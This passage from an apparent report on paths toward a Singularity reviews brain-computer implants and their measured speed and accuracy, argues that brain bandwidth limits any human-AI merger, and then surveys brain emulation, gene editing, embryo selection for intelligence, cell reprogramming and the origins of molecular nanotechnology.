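In the first results from T15, in 2024, errors fell below 3% in some tests, at about 32 words a minute. Researchers were in the room for those tests. The newer paper by Card and colleagues matters more because T15 used the system at home without them. Once his carers were allowed to connect the system themselves, which took about 20 minutes a day, his average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. Over 19 months he used it for more than 3,800 hours, produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job.

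When T15 read sentences from a screen, the system got 99.2% of the words right. It did less well in his own conversations, where he rated 53% of sentences completely correct at once, corrected another 13% himself and rated 26% mostly correct, leaving about 8% wrong. His sentences averaged 10.7 words, so if errors fell at random, about 94% of words were right, or one error in every 17 words. This estimate is rough because he sometimes ran several sentences together and the decoder improved during the study, but it is probably closer to daily life than 99.2%.

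Neuralink announced a faster result on 28 October 2026. In the first week after surgery, a participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute with 5.8% of the words wrong. The trial will include about six people, mainly to check safety over 12 months, according to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). The result is impressive for a first week, but Neuralink has not disclosed whether 75 was the average or the peak, or whether the participant was reading set sentences. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, points out that an average error rate also does not show which words were wrong. A mistake in "chest pain" or in the refusal of a treatment could do far more harm than one in small talk. A language model can increase this risk by replacing what the patient meant with something more probable.

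Paradromics, a company in Texas, implanted its device in its first long-term user in June 2026, a woman in her 60s with a motor neuron disease. By September she could choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren by phone. The company quotes two of her remarks that came out without an error, but two remarks are too few to estimate an error rate.

All these users try to move their mouths, which is tiring. In 2025, a team led by Erin Kunz at Stanford tested whether people could imagine speaking instead. Four participants with implants in the motor cortex silently imagined sentences. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the decoder got between 26% and 54% of the words wrong, depending on the person. Imagined speech produced brain activity similar to that of attempted speech but weaker, which explains the errors and why the two can get mixed up. When participants counted shapes on a screen,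 the decoder picked up some of the numbers in their heads, although nobody had asked them to say anything. The researchers therefore tested a mental password, "chitty chitty bang bang", that switches decoding on, and the system recognised it more than 98% of the time. The study demonstrates decoding of words that a person deliberately forms in their head, but not of thoughts they have not put into words.

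### Sending signals in

Implants that stimulate the nervous system have been around longer than implants that read it. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which convey sound by stimulating the auditory nerve. Vision is harder because it needs many more points of stimulation.

PRIMA, made by the Californian company Science Corporation, treats the most common cause of sight loss in old age, in which the light-sensitive cells at the centre of the retina die but many of the cells behind them survive. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a projector sends it into the eye as near-infrared light. A 2 mm wide chip under the retina converts the light into electric pulses, which stimulate the surviving cells. The optic nerve then carries the resulting signals to the brain.

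In a trial with 38 patients, 80% could see significantly better with the device after a year, and 84% reported reading letters, numbers or words with it. Nineteen patients had serious complications from the operation, most of which doctors resolved within two months. Science Corp. (2026) announced in October that the benefit had lasted for 36 months. The device helps with reading, but patients see only a small, blurred, black-and-white patch in the middle of their view, which they can zoom.

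Neuralink's planned Blindsight implant would bypass the eye and stimulate the visual cortex, so it could in principle help people whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work. Each point of stimulation should produce a dot of light. A version described by Neurotech Reports has 1,680 channels. If every channel produced a separate dot, the user would see a picture of about 41 by 41 dots. No human had the implant at the start of December 2026, when Musk called the first operation imminent. zhangguanghua (2026), in *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*, expects it before the end of the year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given Blindsight a "breakthrough" label, which speeds up its review but doesn't mean the device is safe or works.

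### Who has reached patients

| Company | Where the device sits | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | threads in the brain | more than 30 participants; FDA has allowed a pivotal trial |
| Paradromics | needles in the brain | first long-term user in June 2026; early trial |
| Synchron | vein beside the motor cortex | ten people in trials by 2025 |
| Neuracle (China) | on the membrane around the brain | approved in China in March 2026; on sale |
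| NeuroXess (China) | under that membrane | fast-track review in China since July 2026 |
| Science Corporation | under the retina | approved in Europe in July 2026; on sale |
| Merge Labs | no electrodes in brain tissue | research |

The number of people with Neuralink implants rose from 12 in September 2025 to 21 in January 2026, according to Reuters, and to more than 30 by November. The company still has no product on sale. In November the FDA allowed it to start the kind of trial that a company needs before it can apply for approval, as Silverman explains in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

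China's regulator moved faster, approving Neuracle's NEO system on 13 March 2026. On 13 July, surgeons in Shanghai implanted the first commercial one in a man who had lost much of the use of his hands in a car accident. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026) describes how NEO decodes his intention to move and passes it to an external device that helps his hand. Decoding movement is simpler than decoding speech and needs gentler surgery, which probably helped with approval. Qi (2026) reports in *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* that an implant from NeuroXess, whose flexible electrodes go one layer deeper than NEO's, has entered a fast-track review.

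Science Corporation can sell its PRIMA vision implant in 30 European countries. It planned a few dozen operations in 2026 and about 200 in 2027 (财联社, *脑机接口迎重大突破*, 2026). It raised another $400 million in November (Stan, *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant*, 2026). On the report's grading scale, implants that restore some grip or some central vision are in use, and free-form speech through an implant is demonstrated.

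### Would an implant let people keep pace with AI?

Musk argues for a merger on the grounds that people exchange information with computers far too slowly, and that a wider channel would let them keep up. The implant of Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first recipient, moves a cursor. Any AI he uses runs on a computer, and he reads its answers with his eyes like everyone else. Vance therefore exaggerates in *The Merge*, a long profile of Arbaugh, by writing that AI would be "fused right into his brain".

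Converting words into bits shows how much information the channel carries. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit on average, so a word of about five characters carries about five bits. Multiplying a speed in words per minute by 5 and dividing by 60 therefore gives the speed in bits per second.

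| | Words per minute | Words wrong | Bits per second, correct words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| T15 typing with a head-controlled mouse | 6.3 | not counted | 0.5 |
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 3.9 |
| San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | about 25% | 4.9 |
| T15 reading prompts silently, 2026 | 49.7 | 3.5% | 4.0 |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 5.9 |
| Natural speech | about 160 | close to none | 13 |

The last column overstates the implants' performance, because a listener doesn't know which words are wrong and the San Francisco system had a small vocabulary. Even so, the best implant carries less than half as much information as an ordinary voice. T15's nearly two million words at home come to about 1.2 megabytes, less than one phone photograph.

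Controlling a cursor with an implant is no faster. T15 picked squares on a 14-by-14 grid at 2.9 bits per second, or about one correct square every 2.6 seconds. An eye tracker reached 0.8 bits per second on the same grid, but with bigger squares it reached 2.6, compared with 1.7 for the implant. In 2024, Neuralink reported 8 bits per second for Arbaugh and about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse.

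Better electrodes would presumably close the gap with speech, but it is doubtful that they could go far beyond it, because the brain itself may be the limit. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology collected estimates of how fast people express information when typing, speaking, playing Tetris, solving Rubik's cubes blindfold and doing other tasks. The rate was about 10 bits per second, almost regardless of the task, although the senses take in around a billion. A good typist at 120 words a minute is already at that limit. If Zheng and Meister are right, a healthy user with a perfect implant would still have only about 10 bits per second to send and could, they suggest, use a telephone instead.

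Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski disputed the estimate in 2025, replying that the brain handles far more than 10 bits per second when it controls the body, such as when it keeps a runner upright on rough ground. That is true, but this capacity doesn't much help somebody discuss a research plan with an AI, because the discussion is limited by deliberate thought. Nobody has shown an implant that raises that limit.

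Implants could offer more than extra bandwidth. An implant could detect surprise, doubt or recognition before the user has found words for it, and even a few bits of this information might be useful to an AI system. Stimulation might also improve thinking directly. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a brain region needed for memory, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there. When the researchers stimulated the hippocampus with patterns that had accompanied successful memories, the patients' scores on memory tests rose by about 35%. The study was small and the patients often had poor memories to begin with, so it doesn't show that healthy people would benefit.

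Even if they did, a person with a 35% better memory who could consult an AI without moving a finger would use AI more effectively but would not keep pace with it. A chatbot easily writes 50 words a second, which is 250 bits per second by the same conversion, and its owner can run thousands of copies. When a person has to understand and approve each step, the pair can work only as fast as the person. On present evidence, the case for merging with AI to keep up with it is therefore weak. A faster link between the brain and the computer wouldn't change that, because the person's thinking would also have to speed up.

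### Brain emulation

Brain emulation would move thinking onto a computer. An emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, set out the main steps in a 2008 roadmap. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software would trace every neuron through the images and find the synapses, the contacts where neurons signal to one another. The resulting wiring map is called a connectome. Researchers would then work out how each neuron and synapse behaves, simulate them all and connect the simulation to a real or virtual body.

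Researchers have made the most progress on the mapping step. In 1986 biologists finished mapping the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire project, led from Princeton, published a map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about the size of a grain of sand, which contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare the cells' activity with their connections.

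Brain simulation has gone furthest in the fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of almost the whole fly brain directly from the map of its wiring. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, and most of the predictions they tested in living flies were correct. The model is very simple, with neurons that all share the same electrical properties, stay silent until stimulated, and don't learn. Its success suggests that wiring alone explains a good deal about reflexes.

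In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. Much of the fly's apparent skill came from outside its brain, because engineers had supplied the programs that move the legs and chosen which of the brain's output neurons would trigger them. The brain model did steer the body, but this falls well short of emulating a fly, even though some people hailed it as the first uploaded animal.

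*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, reviews progress since the 2008 roadmap in recording brain activity, mapping wiring and building models. Nobody has yet fully emulated any animal, including the worm, whose wiring was mapped forty years ago. For brains this small, the obstacle is a lack of data on how the neurons behave, not a lack of computing power. Electron microscopes show a synapse's location and size, but not exactly how strong it is, how it changes with experience or how it responds to hormones and other chemicals that drift through the brain. Two brains with the same wiring could differ in these properties and therefore behave differently.

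A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, as many as 620,000 fly brains combined, which makes it far harder to map. Images of the MICrONS sample, about one cubic millimetre, took up 1.6 million gigabytes. A whole human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so images of it at that resolution would fill about 2 trillion gigabytes. The 2025 report estimates that the cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. Mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron, but $860 million at one cent, which a government or a large company could afford. AI already does most of the tracing and will probably improve, though people still have to correct its mistakes.

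The computing power is harder to estimate because it depends on how much detail the simulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10¹⁸ operations a second if simple model neurons are enough, and 10²² if the simulation has to include the electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron. The largest supercomputers can now reach the lower figure. Nobody knows which level of detail is sufficient, so nobody can yet specify what the scanner has to measure. Human brain emulation therefore remains conjectured, although the roadmap lists the steps.

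### What each stage would change

Restoring lost abilities affects the fewest people but changes their lives the most. Before his implant, T15 typed about six words a minute, and now he talks to his family and goes to work. Users also depend on the manufacturer to keep supporting the implant. More than 350 blind people received the Argus II, an earlier retinal implant that went on sale in Europe in 2011. Its manufacturer stopped supporting it around 2020, and some users lost their artificial sight when a part failed and nobody would replace it.

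Using brain interfaces to enhance healthy people depends on eliminating the surgery. Few would accept brain surgery to do what a keyboard does better, but a headset that improved memory or concentration could spread as quickly as the smartphone did. Students and employees might then find it hard to refuse one, and whoever ran the service could collect and misuse data about their brain activity. Sharing thoughts directly is much further off. In a 2018 experiment at the University of Washington, two people wearing scalp electrodes helped a third play a game like Tetris by sending a single yes or no, which the receiver saw as a flash of light, a much slower method than speech.

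Copied minds would change more than either. The owner of one emulated scientist could run a million copies, which would have the same effects on work and power as AGI, and nobody would have to understand how intelligence works. If the hardware allowed it, the copies could run faster than a living brain, a speed no implant can offer. They would also remember a childhood, a family and perhaps the decision to be scanned. Current scanning methods destroy the brain, so the original person would be dead. No country's law settles whether the copy would inherit the person's house or whether switching it off would be murder.

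## Genetic engineering: edited patients and selected embryos

Implants and emulations work around the biology of the brain, whereas genetic engineering would change it. Doctors can now rewrite a single letter of DNA in a living patient. Such editing can repair one gene well if the editor can reach the cells that need it. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can also choose among their embryos by predicted traits, including intelligence. This selection acts on thousands of genetic variants at once, but parents can only pick from the embryos they produce.

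### One wrong letter

KJ Muldoon was born in Philadelphia on 1 August 2024. Within 48 hours he had symptoms of CPS1 deficiency, a disease that affects fewer than one baby in a million, according to The Penn Gazette's *CRISPR's First Custom Cure*. Digesting protein produces ammonia, which poisons the brain. The liver normally turns ammonia into urea in a series of reactions, the first of which needs the enzyme CPS1. About half of babies with the disease die in early infancy. A liver transplant offers the best prospects, but a baby usually has to grow for about six months first, and every surge of ammonia in the meantime can damage the brain.

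KJ had inherited a faulty copy of the CPS1 gene from each parent. His doctors set out to repair one copy, which had a T in place of a C. The change created a stop signal, so his cells stopped building the enzyme less than a quarter of the way through.

DNA has two strands, with A always opposite T and C opposite G. The doctors could therefore turn the T back into a C by using a base editor to change the A opposite it into a G. The editor's guide, made of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, carries 20 letters that match the DNA around the error. About a trillion sequences of that length are possible, and the genome has only three billion letters, so a second exact match is unlikely, though near matches do occur. Once the guide finds its place, the protein attached to it, a modified form of the CRISPR protein Cas9, opens the two strands. *Long-read sequencing and next-generation CRISPR editors*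 explains that an enzyme fused to this protein then converts the A into inosine, a substance the cell reads as G. The modified Cas9 also nicks the opposite strand, and when the cell mends the nick, it copies from the edited strand and puts in a C.

The original CRISPR method cuts both strands of the DNA, and the cell often adds or deletes letters when it repairs the break. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, write that base editors largely avoid this damage. Their main weakness is that they can also change letters near the target.

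The doctors, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) and Kiran Musunuru of the University of Pennsylvania, packed the guide and the RNA instructions for making the editor into tiny bubbles of fat, the kind that carry mRNA vaccines. They then dripped the bubbles into a vein. The bubbles end up in the liver because it helps clean the blood, Musunuru says in *Rare Disease Day at NIH offers update on KJ Muldoon* (2026), an account by the patients' foundation NUCDF. Liver cells make the editor for a short time and then break it down, but the corrected letter stays.

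Developing a similar treatment in mice had taken the team 18 months. KJ's treatment took about six months, including safety tests in monkeys, and the FDA approved its use within a week. His first infusion, on 25 February 2025, took three hours and used a cautious dose of 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight. About three weeks later the doctors tripled the dose, and in April they gave him a third infusion. Seven weeks after the first infusion, he could eat more protein on half as much ammonia-lowering medicine. He went home at ten months old, and CHOP (2026) reported after a year that he was walking and talking and had had no serious side effects.

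Ahrens-Nicklas says the treatment isn't a cure, and KJ still has a milder form of the disease. Nobody knows how many of his liver cells carry the correction, because taking a sample would have been too risky. Some of his improvement could also have other causes, since there was only one patient and no comparison group. The best evidence that the edit worked is that his ammonia is now better controlled when he has a cold, because infections often trigger crises in this disease.

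### From one patient to many

Kiran Musunuru compares the guide to an address that can be changed while the rest of the drug stays the same. If regulators treated every new guide as a new drug, each would need its own trial, but some of these diseases have only a handful of patients in the world. In February 2026 the FDA therefore announced a "plausible mechanism" framework, under which many versions of one editor can count as a single drug. CHOP says good results in as few as five to ten patients could be enough for approval.

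Ahrens-Nicklas is now running a trial that follows this plan. It covers faults in seven genes, including CPS1, and each child gets a custom-made editor. SCGE's registry entry, *Study of LNP.UCD.ABE in Patients With Urea Cycle Disorders*, gives a planned enrolment of seven. Tundra Space's copy of the entry lists the trial as recruiting, with a start in August 2026 and an age range from 24 hours to five years. The US health research agency ARPA-H has committed up to $160 million to similar work, according to insights.bio's *Expanding access across the field*.

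Base editors can make only certain swaps of DNA letters. Prime editors write in a short new sequence, so they can make any swap and also add or remove a few letters. In laboratory tests that CHOP announced in March 2026, a prime editor corrected 30% to 40% of the faulty gene copies in liver tissue. Correcting about 10% is usually thought to be enough for patients with these diseases to benefit. In October, the first patient received a prime editor for Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the liver (Delange, 2026, *First patient receives prime editing therapy for Wilson's disease*).

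Switching a gene off is easier than correcting it, and companies have got further with it. Cohn, Gurugama and colleagues (2026), in *Lonvoguran Ziclumeran*, gave 80 people with hereditary angioedema, a disease that causes dangerous swelling, either a placebo or one infusion that disables a gene in the liver. The treated group had 87% fewer attacks, and the trial recorded no serious side effects. This is strong evidence because neither the patients nor the doctors knew who had received the treatment.

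A similar method may work for much more common conditions. In November 2026 CRISPR Therapeutics announced that one infusion had lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, by an average of 63% after 30 days in ten people with very high levels (Griffin, 2026). The trial had no comparison group and didn't test whether the patients stayed healthier. The method also has risks, and a patient in another company's trial died in late 2025 after severe liver injury.

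Gene editing has been in use since late 2023, when British and American regulators approved Casgevy for sickle cell disease. In that treatment, technicians edit a patient's blood-forming cells outside the body, and doctors put them back. Researchers have also demonstrated editing inside the body.

### Why the brain is harder than the liver

A month after KJ's first infusion, doctors in Shanghai tried to correct the same kind of error, a T that should have been a C, in the brain of a six-year-old girl. Her disorder slowed her mental development but was not fatal. She died seven days after the treatment. Borrell (2026) uncovered the case in *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy*. The researchers had not disclosed it when they published their animal experiments in Nature.

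Fat bubbles in the blood don't reach the brain in useful numbers, so the team injected trillions of viruses into the fluid around the spinal cord. The editor was too big for one virus, so the researchers split its instructions between two kinds, and both had to reach the same neuron (Palmgren, 2026, *Brain-directed gene editing ends in death*). If each kind reached 30% of neurons at random, only 9% would get both. The girl died of a severe immune reaction. All four monkeys in an earlier safety study had suffered liver damage, and the hospital's ethics committee approved the treatment before it had seen the final report. A gene-editing researcher told Caixin that the difficult part was delivering the editor, not correcting the gene.

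Raising intelligence would be harder still, even with perfect delivery. KJ's doctors had one known error to fix, and repairing a modest share of his liver cells was enough to help him. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, nearly all with tiny effects. In one 2015 study, the variant with the largest effect shifted IQ by about half a point, according to *Embryo editing*. Even if many variants were that strong, a gain of 15 points would take about 30 edits. If each edit worked in 90% of cells, only 4% of cells would have all 30.

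Researchers also don't know exactly which DNA letters to change. Their studies compare the DNA of many people and find markers associated with higher scores, but a marker is often only located near the variant that affects the score. Many of these variants affect how the brain grows, so they have already had their effect by adulthood.

### How much embryo selection could add

Embryo selection avoids most of these difficulties. IVF often produces several embryos, and a laboratory can read DNA from a few cells of each. Software then calculates a polygenic score, a prediction made by adding up the small effects of many variants. The parents can use the embryo with the highest score, and nobody needs to know which variants cause the difference.

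The expected gain is the selection intensity multiplied by the spread of scores among the embryos. The intensity is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, on average, in standard deviations. For ten embryos it is about 1.54. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15, and roughly half the genetic variation in a population is found among children of the same parents, so

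gain = intensity × 15 × √(share of variance the score explains ÷ 2)

If a score explains 5% of the variation in IQ, the spread in predicted IQ among siblings is 15 × √0.025, or 2.4 points, and the best of ten embryos should gain about 3.7 points over a random one. Each additional embryo adds less, so with 100 the intensity is only 2.51 and the gain 5.9 points.

Published estimates of the gain from selecting among ten embryos range from 2.5 to 11.5 IQ points. Ehud Karavani and colleagues gave the lowest in 2019, based on the scores available at the time. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, simulates 100,000 families and finds a gain of about 6 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives 9 as an upper limit for scores based on common variants. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the highest figure in *Embryo selection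 for cognitive enhancement* (2014), where they examined what selection could do once prediction was very good. Putting each figure into the formula shows how accurate the score would have to be to produce that gain.

| Estimate | Gain from the best of ten | Share of IQ variance the score must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | 2.5 points | 2% |
| Worked example | 3.7 points | 5% |
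| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | 6 points | 14% |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 9 points | 30% |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 11.5 points | 50% |

The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about how well the score predicts IQ. Shulman and Bostrom's figure requires a score that explains half of all variation in IQ, far more than any available score explains.

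Real couples would gain less than the formula suggests. Many have fewer than ten usable embryos, and the gain in the worked example falls to 2.8 points with five. The best embryo may also fail to implant, and the second best of ten would add only 2.4 points. Scores also predict less well among siblings than among strangers, because they partly reflect the home that educated parents provide, which siblings share.

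The gain is also an average, and is small compared with the usual differences between siblings. With an expected advantage of 3.7 IQ points, the chosen child would score higher than a randomly chosen sibling only about 60% of the time. Karavani's team tested this kind of selection on height, which is easier to predict than IQ, in 28 large families with adult children. The child predicted to be tallest was the tallest in only seven of them.

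### Eggs and sperm from the laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeated selection. Technicians would pick the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make the next set of embryos. Each round might take six months, so a laboratory could produce several generations of embryos before anyone was born.

In their table, choosing the best of ten embryos once adds 11.5 IQ points, and choosing the best of 1,000 adds 24.3. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten would add at most 65 points, and ten rounds at most 130, because each round uses up some of the variation that the next one needs. The 130 figure can't be taken literally in any case, because an IQ score ranks a person against other people, so a score of 230 has no clear meaning.

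 Nobody knows whether the effects of so many variants would keep adding up that far outside the normal range.

Repeated embryo selection in humans is at best a design, and it still lacks laboratory-made human eggs and sperm. Japanese researchers led by Katsuhiko Hayashi have bred healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells, and in 2023 they reported pups with two genetic fathers, although only seven of 630 embryos led to a birth. Nobody has yet had a child from laboratory-grown eggs or sperm. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median date of 2033 for the first such birth, according to *Iterated embryo selection*. The cells could also pick up new mutations during each round of selection in the laboratory.

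### What companies sell, and the objections

Clinics have offered polygenic scores for embryos since 2019, at first only for diseases. In June 2025 the American company Nucleus Genomics launched a $5,999 service that ranks up to 20 embryos and includes IQ and height. Herasight, which started selling its own scores that summer, charged up to $50,000. The effect of such selection on intelligence is unproven. The first child known to have been chosen with polygenic scores was born in 2020, and *Foretelling the Future* points out that most of the data come from models, not from children. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that professional societies have warned that the method isn't ready for clinics.

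The case for screening against disease is somewhat better. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) found that choosing the embryo with the lowest risk can substantially reduce the chance of illness, while rejecting only those with very high risk achieves little. Even so, halving the risk of a disease that affects 1% of people prevents one case per 200 births.

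*Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains that scores work best for people who resemble those in the original studies, most of whom had European ancestry. One comparison across 17 traits found that scores explained about 4.5 times less variance in people of African ancestry. The gain is proportional to the square root of the variance explained, so it would fall by about half, from 3.7 points to 1.7. Larger studies of other populations could fix this.

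Selecting embryos for one trait also affects others, because most variants influence more than one trait. Variants associated with more years of education are also associated with slightly higher rates of bipolar disorder and autism, but with less heart disease. Parents could screen for several traits at once, but each added trait limits how strongly they can select for the others.

The objection from inequality depends on how large the gain is. Rich parents already buy their children tutoring and better schools, and three or four IQ points would add little to that advantage. Twenty or more points would widen the gap much more, especially since the children could pass part of the gain on to their own children.

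### Editing embryos

Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so descendants inherit the change. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a third edited child was born later. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics can already prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm.

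The experiment was meant to copy a natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, but the girls got different changes that nobody had tested. At least one girl seemed to be a mosaic, with some cells edited and others not. A court sentenced He to three years in prison.

Mosaicism arises when the editor is still working after the embryo has begun to divide. A laboratory can test a few cells from an embryo but can't rule out errors in the others. Cutting both strands of DNA is also riskier in embryos than in adults. In 2020 a team at Columbia University found that these cuts often caused embryos to lose part or all of a chromosome. Base editing should reduce that danger, and in June 2026 researchers reported using it on human embryos (The Irish Times, *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions*, 2026). Some scientists feared that the work would encourage others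 to try for a pregnancy with edited embryos (Tangermann, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, 2026).

Several companies want to make embryo editing safe enough to use. Preventive, based in San Francisco, announced about $30 million of funding in 2025, and Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio started work around the same time. They talk mainly about preventing inherited disease, but few couples need editing for that. If each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene, on average three-quarters of their embryos will escape the disease, and a clinic can choose one of those. Editing would be the only option in rare cases, such as when both parents have the disease.

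The stronger argument concerns common diseases. In 2025 Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated that changing fairly few genetic variants could in theory greatly reduce the risk of heart disease, Alzheimer's disease and diabetes. The calculation assumes that researchers know which variants cause these diseases and that the edits do no harm elsewhere, and neither is true yet.

A 2020 survey found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none expressly allowed it. Britain forbids it, and China made it a crime after the He case. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications for clinical trials of the procedure, which blocks them without an outright ban. In 2025 three international bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, but a company could still look for a country with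 no rules.

### Making old cells younger

Other researchers want to use genes to reverse ageing in living people. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi showed that four genes can turn an adult mouse cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. The process also removes many chemical marks that build up on DNA with age. But the body can't use the resulting cells, because a skin or nerve cell that loses its specialised identity stops doing its job and may form a tumour.

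Partial reprogramming switches the genes on briefly to try to make a cell younger without changing its type. In 2016, a team at the Salk Institute in California did this for two days a week in mice with a disease that causes premature ageing, and the mice lived about 30% longer. In 2020, David Sinclair's group at Harvard used three of the four genes, leaving out the one most closely linked to cancer, and restored some sight in mice with damaged optic nerves.

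Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, received FDA permission in January 2026 for the first human trial. Doctors inject viruses carrying the three genes into one eye of patients with glaucoma or a type of optic nerve stroke, and the genes work only while the patient takes a particular antibiotic. The eye suits a first test for much the same reason the liver suits editing. It is easy to reach and needs only a small dose, and an accident there is unlikely to kill the patient. The trial mainly tests safety, and even a complete success would show only that one tissue can recover, not that people can live longer. Reprogramming has been demonstrated in mice, but rejuvenating a whole person is still conjecture.

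### Inheritance is slow

In 1962, Good suggested a fallback if machines fell short, which was to breed people clever enough to improve them. Embryo selection is a gentler version of the same idea, and it is also slow. A child conceived in December 2026 will turn 27, a normal age for finishing a doctorate, in 2054. At 3.7 points a generation, raising the average by 15 points would take four generations, or more than a century, even if every couple took part. Repeated selection in the laboratory could shorten the time between generations, but the resulting child would still have to grow up.

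AI is improving much faster than embryo selection could improve people. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency with which models choose experiments has recently doubled every three months. That pace may not last, but it would have to slow enormously before a generation of selected children could catch up. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. Inherited enhancement therefore matters as a route to a Singularity only if AI stalls for decades.

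### What would change

Medicine would change first. Thousands of rare diseases come from a fault in a single gene, and most have no good treatment. If regulators accept a family of gene editors as a single drug, a child's diagnosis could lead to a treatment within months. For now, this applies mainly to diseases that can be treated in the liver. After KJ's treatment, Musunuru and Ahrens-Nicklas received thousands of requests and could not help with most of them. For common conditions, one infusion in middle age might replace decades of pills, which many patients stop taking.

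Curing diseases one at a time would lengthen life less than people tend to expect. Eliminating all cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy in rich countries, because most of the people saved are old and would soon die of something else. An adult's risk of death doubles roughly every eight years, so a treatment that slowed ageing enough to halve that risk at every age would add about eight years. People would also spend more of their lives in good health. Pensions, careers and inheritance would have to change.

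Embryo selection could widen or narrow the range of human abilities. A shift of 3.7 IQ points would hardly affect the average child, but it would raise the share of children with an IQ above 145 from about 1.3 to 2.9 in a thousand. Repeated selection, if it worked, could produce people more capable than anyone who has ever lived. The range could narrow if most parents made the same choices. In Denmark, nearly all pregnant women accept screening for Down's syndrome, and most end the pregnancy after a diagnosis. In 2019, 18 children with the condition were born there.

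## Nanotechnology: building objects atom by atom

Cells contain molecular machines called ribosomes, which read strands of RNA and join amino acids one by one into the proteins the RNA specifies. KJ's liver cells used their ribosomes to make the gene editor that treated him. Nanotechnology, as writers on the Singularity usually use the word, would extend this kind of construction to diamond, silicon crystals and metals, which ribosomes can't make. Nobody has built a machine that does this, but since 2025 a company in Ottawa has demonstrated the basic chemical operation, a few atoms at a time.

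### Two meanings of nanotechnology

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, or about four silicon atoms side by side. Ordinary nanotechnology makes materials and devices with parts roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across, and it has been in use for decades. The fat bubbles that carried KJ's treatment are one example, and computer chips are another. *A Carbon Layer Just 0.8 Nanometers Thick Could Help Chips Keep Shrinking* (Jain, 2026) describes a film that insulates even when it is only a few atoms thick and stops copper from leaking out of a chip's wiring.

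These methods handle atoms in bulk. To grow a thin film, for example, engineers choose the gas, temperature and pressure, and chemistry determines where each of the billions of atoms settles.

A molecular assembler is a proposed machine that would build objects by mechanosynthesis, which means making or breaking chemical bonds at a chosen site by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. An assembler might also build copies of itself. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s to describe this goal. He switched to "molecular manufacturing" after chemists and chipmakers began using "nanotechnology" for their own work.

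### Drexler's factory

In a 1959 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that factories could build ever smaller factories until the machines were arranging atoms. Drexler turned this into a research proposal, first in a 1981 journal article and then in a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986). He expected assemblers to build almost anything without pollution, greatly extend human life and open up the solar system. He also warned that self-copying assemblers could threaten all life on Earth.

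Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a factory that would fit on a desk. He summarised the design in letters published in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Conveyors carry molecules to tiny positioning devices, which press them together so that they react. Larger devices join the resulting parts into bigger parts, and still larger ones assemble a product big enough to see, such as another factory. Computers control every movement, and the design includes no free-roaming robots.

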